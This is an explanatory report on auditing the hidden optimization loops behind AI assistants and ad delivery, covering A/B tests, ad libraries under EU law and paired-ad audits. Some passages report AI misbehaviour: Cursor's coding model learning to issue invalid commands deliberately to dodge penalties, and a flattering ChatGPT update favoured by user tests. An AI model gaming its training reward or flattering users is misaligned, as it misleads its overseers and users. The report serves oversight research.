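# Auditing optimization that happens out of public view in deployed AI systems

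## What does it mean to optimize an AI system out of public view?

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT keep changing them after release. They test different versions, often on their own users, score each on some metric, and keep the one that scores best. This repeated cycle is an optimization loop. Most of it happens inside the company, so the public sees the assistant's responses and occasional release notes, but seldom the tests, the metrics or the rejected versions.

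Online advertising used such loops long before chatbots did. For about a decade, outsiders have tried to oversee the advertising loops through experiments, third-party audits and ad libraries (public, searchable archives of the ads on a platform). Those efforts are probably the closest precedent for checking how a company tunes an assistant.

### One turn of the loop

A round of optimization starts when someone proposes a change, which may be as small as a new link color or as large as a retrained model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Engineers test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them into one candidate model. Staff run automated evaluations and safety tests on the candidate, and do "vibe checks", in which they talk to it themselves.

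If the candidate looks promising, the company tries it on users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. Each version, together with its users, is an arm of the test. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, insist that assignment be random, so that the groups are alike and any later difference comes from the version. They also insist that it be persistent, so that returning users get the same version each time.

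Software then logs what people do and turns the logs into metrics. A well-run test has one main criterion, which the team agrees on beforehand, plus "guardrail" metrics that must not get worse, typically including software crashes. For ChatGPT, OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. A launch metric is any measure that helps decide which version is released.

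Someone at the company compares how the versions performed and picks one. The company releases it to everyone and tests the next candidate against it. Kohavi, Tang and Xu put the typical gain from a successful change at 0.1% to 2%, so progress comes from many small gains adding up. Unmeasured side effects can add up in the same way.

Most of this is ordinary product work, and it often makes products better. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a test on 3.8 million possibly affected users in which Microsoft blocked malware from inserting ads into pages of its search engine, Bing. People found useful links faster, and the affected pages loaded hundreds of milliseconds sooner. Testing also protects users from bad ideas, since only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. Secrecy does not imply wrongdoing either. For example, Google tried 41 shades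 of blue on its results pages and does not report how each shade performed. Large companies run thousands to tens of thousands of these tests a year, so an auditor could not study each one closely and would need a way to choose which to examine.

### Four forms of the loop

The A/B test of finished versions is the simplest form. Users' behavior decides which version survives, but it does not alter the versions themselves.

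Training on user feedback goes further, because users' reactions help shape the model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a response and leave a heart, which they do for roughly one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a separate model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart. They used its predictions as a reward signal, a score used in training to make some responses more likely and others less likely. They also used two other reward signals, for helpfulness and safety.

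Han and colleagues then built three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version drew 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the 0.3 version drew 28% more. Both scored lower on the researchers' own measures of helpfulness and safety. In the paper's introduction, they nonetheless describe the gain in hearts as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which does not fit well with those lower scores.

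Continuous online learning shortens the update cycle until the product is nearly always in training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor does this with Composer, its coding model. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current model, converts users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the model, checks it for regressions and deploys it. In A/B tests, Composer's code edits stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

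The same loop also trained Composer to issue invalid commands deliberately. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer could avoid a penalty by issuing one on a task it would probably fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A user would have seen an occasional malfunction and had no way to connect it to a rule about which training examples to discard.

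Ad delivery is the oldest of the four forms. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes targeting, the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad, from ad delivery, the platform's choice of who within that audience sees it. Whenever a slot opens on someone's screen, the platform holds an automatic auction among the ads whose audience includes that person. It may weigh each ad's predicted relevance as well as the advertiser's bid, and it predicts relevance from how people responded to earlier ads. Ad delivery therefore selects pairings of ads with people, whereas the other three forms select versions of a product. In all four, a company uses a private metric to decide what each user gets.

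### An invented test

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users. Its maker puts 5% of them, or 500,000 people, on a new version B, and compares them with an equal group on the current version A. After 28 days the two arms look like this:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the arm | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Users who return within 28 days | 40.0% (200,000) | 40.6% (203,000) |
| Share of users' false claims that the assistant endorses | 10% | 12% |

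A gap of 0.6 percentage points in the return rate looks like nothing much. The usual way to find out whether it could be luck is a test for a difference between two proportions, of the kind taught in Penn State's *Lesson 9*. It divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly how far apart two arms would drift by chance if the versions were equally good. Across both arms 40.3% of users returned, so:

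standard error = √(0.403 × 0.597 × (1/500,000 + 1/500,000)) ≈ 0.00098

z = 0.006 / 0.00098 ≈ 6.1

Two equally good versions would produce a gap this wide about once in a billion tests. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. With only 1,000 users in each arm, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the same gap would be indistinguishable from chance. A company with enough users can therefore detect, and act on, effects far too small for any single user to notice.

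A company that measures only return visits will release B. If the effect holds across all 10 million users, 60,000 more of them will come back within 28 days. The assistant will also endorse two more of every hundred false claims that users make, which can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it. The company could have checked for this with little work. Grading about 3,800 messages with false claims from each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%.

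Because assignment was random, B caused both changes, but people may have come back for some reason other than the assistant agreeing with them. B might also be faster, or better at recipes. To find out whether agreeableness brought people back, the company would have to vary it and hold everything else constant.

Something similar happened with a real product, Microsoft's Bing. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in an experiment gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so a decision based only on those two metrics would have favored shipping the bug. The metrics rose because people had to search again when the first results were useless, and the ads looked better by comparison.

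As a remedy, Kohavi and colleagues proposed optimizing sessions per user, since satisfied people come back more often. This metric is close to the return rate in the invented test. OpenAI reasons similarly in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it reports tracking whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Inferring usefulness from return visits seems fairly safe for a search engine, because people who get bad results can go to a competitor. It is less safe for an assistant, which people may revisit because it is pleasant to talk to. OpenAI had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update for excessive flattery, after A/B tests in which users seemed to like it.

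### Why outputs do not reveal the choice

After version B is released, an outsider who tests it carefully with enough prompts can establish that it endorses about 12% of false claims. But version A is gone, so the outsider has no evidence that a version with a lower rate existed or that the company rejected it.

The metric is even harder to discover. B might have won on return visits, thumbs-up ratings or running costs, and the released model would be exactly the same in each case, so no number of prompts can reveal which metric the company used. Prompts also can't reveal whether the company never measured endorsement of false claims or measured it and decided that the extra visits were worth it, though an auditor would judge those two companies very differently.

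In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formally study a related problem in machine learning, inferring a reward function (the rule that scores behavior) from data such as expert demonstrations. Often several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. Their result does not directly cover launch decisions, but the objectives behind those look, if anything, harder to recover, because people make the decisions by weighing several numbers along with their own judgment.

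While a test is still running, two outside researchers who get different answers from the same assistant may be in different arms of the test, or they may just be seeing the normal randomness of a language model. They can't easily tell which without the list of who was assigned to each arm.

### What an outside auditor could have access to

In an external audit, someone independent of a company systematically checks its claims or conduct against evidence and a stated standard. Writers on AI disagree about how much access the word "audit" implies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit of a leading AI developer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any structured evaluation of how well models and methods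 meet set criteria. This report uses the wider sense because it covers black-box audits, which use only a system's inputs and outputs.

Three kinds of access matter for auditing an optimization loop, and access to outputs is the weakest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much, because outputs provide concrete evidence about the particular system and an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly. Casper and colleagues stress that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on what the auditor thought to ask. In the invented test, an auditor with access only to outputs would learn the 12% figure and little else.

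Access to records means access to the experiment record, which documents a test's versions, how the company assigned users, the metrics, the results and the decision. It overlaps with what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes documentation and the findings of internal evaluations. The auditor would find the 40.0% and the 40.6% in the record, and could see that the company based its decision on return visits. If nobody had measured endorsement of false claims, the auditor could not learn about it from the record.

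The power to run tests would fill this gap. An auditor could then have the company grade messages from both arms for false claims, or keep some users on version A for longer to see whether the difference lasts. Complete access to the model is no substitute for this power. What Casper and colleagues call white-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's inner workings and retrain it, but the auditor can't measure a return rate on a laboratory copy because it has no users.

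Audit findings go out of date, however much access the auditor has. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Cursor can replace its model within five hours, so any single version may be gone before the audit is written up, and an auditor there would have to examine the training loop that produces the versions.

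## What do ad libraries show, and what do they leave out?

Ad libraries give outsiders access to a platform's outputs and a small part of its records. Platforms have offered them since 2018, so researchers have had time to test how much the libraries reveal about the loop that decides who sees which ad.

### Why platforms opened their archives

During the 2016 US presidential election, foreign advertisers posing as Americans bought political ads on Facebook, and some paid in rubles. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes the response by Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta. In 2018 Facebook began requiring political advertisers to provide an identity document and a confirmed US address, and it opened its Ad Library the same year. Google launched an archive of political ads that summer. Congress was considering new rules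 for online political ads, and *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues, 2022) describes the libraries as an attempt to stave off regulation.

The stated aim of Facebook's policy was to make "political ads more transparent and advertisers more accountable", which, as Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues point out, leaves out the platform's own part in distributing the ads. At the time of the 2020 election, Facebook's library listed each political ad's content, its sponsor, rough ranges for its cost and impressions (the number of times it appeared), and the age, gender and state of the people who saw it. Google's library was similar, but listed the ages, genders and locations the advertiser had targeted instead of those of the people who saw the ad. Outsiders need both the targeting and the audience data for the same ad to see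 what the platform's delivery system contributed, and neither library supplied both.

Ad libraries disclosed much less about ordinary ads than about political ones. Carah, Hayden and colleagues (2024), in *Observing “tuned” advertising on digital platforms*, audited the ad transparency that five companies offered in Australia. Only Meta and Google had broad public libraries. Meta showed a non-political ad only while its campaign was running, Google showed it for 30 days, and neither disclosed its cost or reach. In Google's library, users could find ads for Captain Morgan rum only by searching for the parent company, Diageo.

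Even these limited archives have been useful. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues collected more than 800,000 political ads from the two months before the 2020 election. They found that platforms removed or labeled some ads only after millions of impressions, and flagged some ads but not others with the same content. No single user could have noticed either pattern. Their analysis also suggested that platforms charged campaigns different rates to reach particular regions and demographic groups, but the researchers warn that the data are too noisy and incomplete for firm conclusions. Regulators use the archives too. Meta's policy staff complained in a 2024 document obtained by Reuters that regulators "will open up the ads library and show us multiple similar scam ads".

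### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, made ad archives compulsory for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 39, anyone must be able to search the archive by several criteria at once or query it through a programming interface. Each ad must stay in the archive for a year after it last ran, and the platform must make reasonable efforts to keep the information accurate and complete.

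ÖIAT's *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), from an Austrian research institute, compares the archives of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat with these requirements:

| What Article 39(2) requires | What ÖIAT found in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| The ad's content and the dates it ran (points a and d) | Complete on Meta and Google. Snapchat sometimes omits the link. TikTok omits the caption, hashtags and link. |
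| On whose behalf it ran, and who paid (b and c) | All four have these fields, but advertisers can enter whatever they like. |
| Whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups, and the main parameters for including or excluding people (e) | Meta gives age, gender and location; Snapchat gives age and gender. TikTok gives age, gender and country, and occasionally interests or past interactions. Google gives only broad categories. |
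| Posts that creators have declared as commercial (f) | Google has no section for them. The other three do, but creators label so few posts that the sections are practically unusable. |
| How many people it reached, with a breakdown by country for the targeted groups (g) | Meta and Snapchat give precise figures. TikTok and Google give wide ranges, such as 0 to 1,000. |

The list has no field for an ad's price or for the goal the advertiser asked the platform to pursue, such as clicks or purchases. The missing goal is the more serious gap for someone auditing the loop, because the goal helps determine what the delivery system optimizes.

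Point (e) covers the audience the advertiser intended, which may differ from the one the platform chose. Recital 95, in the law's preamble, says that repositories should include "both information about targeting criteria and delivery criteria". But a recital guides how a law is interpreted and does not create a duty by itself, so a platform has some room to argue that it need not explain delivery.

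Advertisers see more in their own dashboards than ad libraries publish. They can choose contexts, interests and lists of existing customers to target, or ask for a "lookalike" audience that resembles those customers. They also choose how to pay, and the platform reports the impressions and total cost. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues propose that libraries should, at a minimum, publish everything advertisers can see about costs, impressions and targeting. This seems reasonable, since the platforms already produce the data. It would not expose the whole optimization loop, though, because advertisers can't see everything the delivery system does either.

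### How the archives held up

In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues checked public ad archives against the ads users saw. Volunteers in Germany installed a browser extension that recorded each ad and its "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice. The researchers sampled 3,500 notices from each of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), all from September 2024 to March 2025, and looked for the corresponding ads in the archives.

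Of 351 Facebook ads with a valid identifier, 170 (48%) were absent from Meta's library, as were 39 of 438 Instagram ads (9%). The missing ads were recent enough that Meta should still have been storing them, and the researchers could not establish why they were missing. Google's archive has no identifier in common with the ads that users see, so the researchers could link only 189 YouTube ads to a unique entry.

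For the ads they could match, they checked whether the archive listed the kinds of targeting given in the user's notice. Meta's library always matched the notices on age and gender, but it omits interests, customer lists and lookalike audiences. X's archive left out 68% of the interest targeting, 93% of the customer lists and 99% of the lookalike audiences. Google's left out 42% of the interest targeting and every lookalike audience. Interests and lookalike audiences depend heavily on the platform's own inferences about people, so the archives omit much of the information that an auditor of the loop most needs.

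ÖIAT still rates Meta as meeting the targeting requirement, while Benzaamia and colleagues consider its omissions incompatible with the law. They seem to disagree about how much a platform must disclose to provide the "main parameters".

To find out whether an archive separates the advertiser's choices from the platform's, Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube campaign. They chose a location, France, because Google requires one, and left every other targeting option unrestricted. They also switched on the settings that let Google find a suitable audience. Google's archive then listed location, demographic information and contextual signals as targeting parameters chosen by the advertiser. Either Google's system had used the last two and the archive wrongly attributed them to the advertiser, or nobody had used them and the entry was wrong. One campaign can't show how common this error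 is, but it is unlikely to be isolated, because none of the three companies' archives has a field for the platform's own choices. The researchers wanted to repeat the test on X, but X did not approve them as advertisers during the study.

The search tools are unreliable as well. ÖIAT's staff noted ads in their feeds and then looked for them in the archives. They could not find most of the Snapchat ads, and on TikTok obvious search terms often failed. Google allows searches only by advertiser or web address, so it is hard to find, say, every ad for a miracle cure. Benzaamia and colleagues cite two earlier tests that also found problems with ad archives. In one, from 2020, Edelson and others found that advertisers could easily manipulate the disclosures in Facebook's library or avoid having their ads classed as political. In the other, the Mozilla Foundation judged no major platform's archive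 adequate for systemic auditing.

### Enforcement against X and TikTok

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) summarizes the three breaches behind the fine: X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, it failed to give researchers the required access to data, and its ad repository was neither transparent enough nor reliably accessible. PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* reports that the complaints about the repository included access barriers and excessive processing delays. Benzaamia and colleagues also found access limited, as they could get X's ad data only in bulk, one advertiser at a time.

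X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case, and that the Commission says it has the evidence to defend the fine. X has also submitted a plan to comply, which the Commission accepted on July 16, 2026, giving X six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). The deadline falls in January 2027, and it is too early to judge whether the fine has improved the archive.

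TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments, which the Commission accepted on the same day it fined X. TikTok promised to show complete ads with their links, add new information within 24 hours, and disclose targeting parameters and the demographics of the people reached. The deadlines run from two to twelve months. In April 2026, after the first deadline should have passed, ÖIAT found that TikTok had done none of this.

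### How Meta cleaned up its search results

A library can also mislead even when every entry in it is genuine. In December 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about Japan, where regulators were searching the Ad Library for scam ads. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

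Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams in the library, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator told the press that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, which one document describes as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that searches show only active ads by default and any ad appearing in a new search goes through Meta's enforcement checks again.

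Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there is nothing misleading about this. Stone said that staff remove the ads from Meta's platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library means fewer scams overall, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

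Each deletion removes a real scam, as Stone says, but the deletions also limit what regulators can infer from their searches. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches would turn up 500 of them. Deleting those 500 cuts the number of scams by 5% but the number that regulators find by 100%. The search results were a rough sample of the platform, and they stop being one once the company knows which searches regulators run. A random sample of all ads would be much harder to clean up in advance, but keyword search doesn't provide one.

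Deleted ads are also hard to study. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* notes that Meta archives political and issue ads but not standard marketing ads. A scam ad that passes for ordinary marketing can therefore leave no public record once it is deleted.

### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

Platforms also explain individual ads to the people who see them. Facebook introduced its "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices in 2014, and Article 26 of the DSA now requires "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determine who sees an ad. According to Benzaamia and colleagues, Andreou and others found in 2018 that Facebook's notices were often incomplete or misleading.

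More recent measurements of Facebook's ad explanations seem to conflict. Benzaamia and colleagues rated 98.6% of the explanations on Facebook and 99.6% on Instagram as precise, while 98.9% of those on YouTube were broad, with phrases such as "Your activity". But in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 Facebook ads from 201 participants and found that 67% of the ads for local businesses and services came with only generic explanations.

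The two studies mostly differ in what they count. A notice that an advertiser wants to reach people over 18 in the United States is precise by the first study's standard, because it names a category and a value, but generic by the second's, because it fits nearly every adult in the country and doesn't explain why this person saw an ad for a dentist in one particular town. Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta's Advantage+ tools are responsible for such generic notices. These tools let advertisers leave the choice of audience to Meta's AI, so there may be no specific targeting choice to report. The researchers could not confirm this, because the notices don't show which ads used the tools.

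They also tested whether users can act on what they learn. Facebook lets people choose to "See less" of a topic. The researchers asked a random half of their participants to do so for either parenting or body weight control, then compared the ads that both halves saw over about two weeks:

| Share of ads related to the topic | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, chose "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
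| Parenting, did not | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight control, chose "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight control, did not | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, which is a little stronger than their data support. For both topics, people who chose "See less" fared better than the others, and with at most 22 ads per person, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also sent many participants to websites related to their topic, which probably explains why ads about body weight increased in both groups. Still, users who expect the button to stop nearly all such ads would be disappointed.

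Benzaamia and colleagues found signs that YouTube's explanation for an ad depends on the viewer's settings. They created four new profiles, ran 60 searches and identified 11 ads that all four profiles received. For the same ads from the same campaigns, the profile with personalization and search history switched on was given "Search Terms" as a reason, while the other three were given only the time of day and general location. Eleven ads is a small sample, but the result suggests that Google used search terms for all four profiles and disclosed this to only one.

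Benzaamia and colleagues examined 38,011 of Facebook's notices from 2017 to 2025 and found that Facebook came to separate the advertiser's choices from its own inferences. That was an improvement, but the notices also became less informative, because Facebook replaced details the advertiser had selected, such as employer or education, with broad topics.

### What a perfect archive would still miss

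Most of these faults can be fixed, but Carah and colleagues argue that fixing them would not be enough, because advertising has moved from targeting to what they call tuning. The advertiser supplies images, text and perhaps a customer list. The platform's model tests combinations on users, tracks their responses and keeps adjusting which ad goes to whom. A library stores only the ads that went through this optimization loop. Its age and gender fields reveal little about an audience that a model has assembled from patterns of behavior. Carah and colleagues also expect that generative AI will increasingly produce ads on demand, which would leave no fixed ad to archive. AI assistants already present this problem because they write a new response each time.

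They propose studying sequences of ads instead. The Australian Ad Observatory, a project in which 1,904 volunteers shared the ads in their Facebook feeds, collected 737,418 sightings of 328,107 different ads. One volunteer saw alcohol ads more often later in the day, with peaks at 6pm and after 8pm. Of two other volunteers the researchers compared, one received alcohol ads at a steady rate and the other in two intense bursts. That difference might matter a great deal to someone trying to drink less, but an ad library can't show it because it doesn't record what any one person saw.

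Carah and colleagues suggest that ad libraries serve the platforms' interests by keeping researchers busy with bad ads and advertisers instead of the system that distributes the ads. Facebook's stated purpose for its library fits this reading. But the scams and inconsistent moderation that people have found in the libraries were worth finding, so it makes more sense to collect sequences of ads as well as individual ads than to give up on libraries.

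Sequences are still outputs, so they can't show whether the bursts of alcohol ads came from the advertisers' schedules, the volunteer's browsing or the platform's model. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to control the advertiser's side and change one thing at a time, as some have done by buying ads themselves.

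## How did outsiders measure ad delivery they could not see?

Several teams have measured ad delivery without the platform's help by buying ads and comparing whom they reached. Anyone can buy an ad on Facebook, and buyers know what they asked for. If researchers buy two ads with the same instructions and the ads reach different people, the instructions can't be the reason. Other teams have recruited volunteers to share the ads they receive.

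### How the auction picks an ad

Instagram, which Meta owns, explains in its help pages that its auction gives each ad a "total value score". The highest score wins. It depends on what the advertiser bids, on Meta's prediction of how the user will respond and on Meta's rating of the ad's quality. Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction*, a guide for advertisers, gives a rough formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

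The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to produce that result. Multiplying the two gives the average value of showing the ad to that user once.

Suppose an employer advertises a lumber job and a cashier job to the same 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Both ads have the same budget, a bid of $1 per click and a quality score worth half a cent. Each ad enters one auction per person. The platform predicts that men are slightly more likely to click on the lumber ad, and women on the cashier ad:

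| | Predicted click rate | Total value | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumber ad, men | 2.0% | $1 × 0.020 + $0.005 = 2.5 cents | 750 of 1,000 |
| Lumber ad, women | 1.5% | $1 × 0.015 + $0.005 = 2.0 cents | 250 of 1,000 |
| Cashier ad, men | 1.5% | 2.0 cents | 250 of 1,000 |
| Cashier ad, women | 2.0% | 2.5 cents | 750 of 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the best rival ad is worth 1.8 cents in a quarter of the auctions, 2.2 cents in half of them and 2.8 cents in the rest. Under that assumption, the lumber ad's audience is 75% men and the cashier ad's is 25% men. The predictions differ by only half a percentage point, but each auction has a single winner, so a small difference can decide many of them.

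Competition among advertisers can also skew an ad's audience. Ali and colleagues ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men at the lowest budgets and less than 45% men at the highest, probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women and an ad with a small budget loses those auctions. Anyone comparing two ads therefore has to give them equal budgets.

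### The paired-ad experiment

A paired-ad experiment has four steps:

1. **Build an audience of known makeup.** Facebook tells advertisers the age, gender and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. Ali and colleagues got around this with North Carolina's public voter records. They uploaded white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so a viewer's location indicated their race. For housing ads they also ran a version with the regions swapped, in case people in one region simply liked different houses.
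2. **Make two ads that differ in a chosen feature.** Both get the same audience, budget, bidding strategy and schedule, so they face the same competitors and the same people online.
3. **Collect the platform's delivery reports.** Ali and colleagues requested new figures every two minutes.
4. **Compare the two audiences with each other, not with a 50–50 split.** More women than men may be online that day, but this affects both ads equally.

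Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which drew millions of impressions. A bodybuilding ad reached over 75% men on average and a cosmetics ad over 90% women, although the researchers had aimed both at adults of any gender. They then removed parts of the ads to find out which caused the gap. With a blank image and no text, but still linking to different websites, the bodybuilding ad reached 48% men and the cosmetics ad 40%. Restoring the headline and text changed little, but restoring the image brought back the full gap.

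Facebook might have predicted the difference, or users might have created it by reacting to the first few showings. To find out which, the researchers swapped the two images after about six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, while men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

Researchers also ran Facebook ads with stereotypically masculine and feminine photos made 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the photo. Among all US users, men made up about 60% of the audience for the invisible masculine images and about 45% for the invisible feminine ones, much the same as for the visible versions. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and choosing audiences accordingly, though it may have learned to do so from users' reactions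 to earlier ads.

Delivery was also skewed by gender and race for ads for real job listings. Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job, with five photos for each, to the same target audience for 24 hours. The users who saw the lumber job ads were over 90% men and over 70% white, while those who saw the janitor job ads were over 65% women and over 75% Black. Among the housing ads, an estimated 27% of the users who saw luxury rentals were white, compared with 49% for cheap houses for sale. They caution that these figures describe their own ads, and that other lumber ads might reach a different audience.

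### Was it just qualifications?

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. US employment law allows preferences based on genuine occupational qualifications, though it is unclear whether that law covers ad platforms at all. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed an experiment to test this defense. They paired real jobs that need similar qualifications but have different shares of women in the existing workforce:

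| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewelry stores) |

If qualifications were all that mattered, both ads in a pair should reach about the same share of women. The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn with three different audiences, for 18 paired runs at $50 per ad. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so they again used voter records to infer it, this time choosing men from some counties and women from others.

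All nine Facebook runs were significantly skewed. Delivery of the driver and engineer ads matched the gender makeup of the existing workforces, with Domino's ads reaching more men than Instacart's and Netflix's reaching more women than Nvidia's. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant skew. The ninth barely crossed the threshold, and the paper is inconsistent about its direction. That run is weak evidence, because nine tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

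LinkedIn's good result is less certain than it sounds, however. LinkedIn hides the location of viewers in counties where an ad reached only one or two people, which left 31% to 43% of impressions without a known gender in the runs the paper breaks down. The two ads in one sales pair had only 305 and 358 usable impressions. With so few, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 percentage points and could easily have missed a smaller one.

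Facebook could also blame the advertiser for the skew, because these ads used a "conversion" objective, under which the platform looks for people likely to act. Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook runs with a "reach" objective, under which the platform only tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job were still significantly skewed. The advertiser's objective seems to account for some of the skew and Facebook's choices for the rest.

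Pairing jobs with similar qualifications does not control for differences in interest. Women might be more likely to click on an Instacart ad, in which case a system that predicted clicks accurately would also skew delivery. Imana and colleagues argue that the platform may still be responsible for the outcome. Their experiment rules out qualifications as a defense of the skew on Facebook, at least for these jobs, but does not show why the skew arose. Both studies predate the change Meta made to its auction after a 2022 settlement. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes that change as an effort to align an ad's actual audience more closely with its eligible one.

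### Advertisers' own tests have the same problem

Advertisers can compare two ads using the A/B testing tools that platforms provide. These tools randomly assign users to be eligible for one ad or the other, but the delivery system then selects which eligible users see it. Marketing researchers call the resulting difference in audiences divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, documented differences in who saw 14 Facebook ads they tested in a recruitment campaign for the City of Detroit. The ads reached 96,150 people in three weeks. Ads for a domestic violence officer, which pictured mostly women, reached an audience that was 52.2% women, compared with 47.4% for ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. The gap is modest, but gender is one of the few traits Facebook reports, and the audiences may have differed more on traits it doesn't report.

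Differences of this kind can even make the worse ad win. Braun and Schwartz use the example of a landscaping firm, to which these invented numbers apply:

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate among keen gardeners | 5% | 4% |
| Click rate among everyone else | 2% | 1% |
| Keen gardeners as a share of viewers | 20% | 80% |
| Overall click rate | 2.6% | 3.4% |

Ad A does better with both groups, but Ad B wins the test because the platform showed it mostly to gardeners. The firm can't find this out because the platform reports only the overall rates.

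Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) defend the design in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. They argue that advertisers usually want to know how each ad will perform with the audience it would reach in normal use, and that the test measures this. It doesn't measure which ad is more persuasive. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, object to how marketing researchers have described such tests.

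Burtch and colleagues also had data that no outsider could get. They compared audiences across 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers Meta's ad system uses to summarize each user. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, 0.16% of the comparisons exceeded that threshold.

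Advertisers can reduce divergent delivery by choosing reach as the objective and making every setting identical except the ad itself. Burtch and colleagues found no clear imbalance in tests with the strictest settings, but only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and they found only 17 more in another two years of data. Researchers still have to plan around divergent delivery. The field experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), for example, optimized its ads for reach to limit it. Outsiders can check whether delivery was balanced only for age and gender, and Burtch and colleagues warn that balance on those two doesn't guarantee balance on other traits.

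### Volunteers who share their ads

Paired ads reveal how a platform treats the auditor's own ads. To study everyone else's, researchers need to see what users receive.

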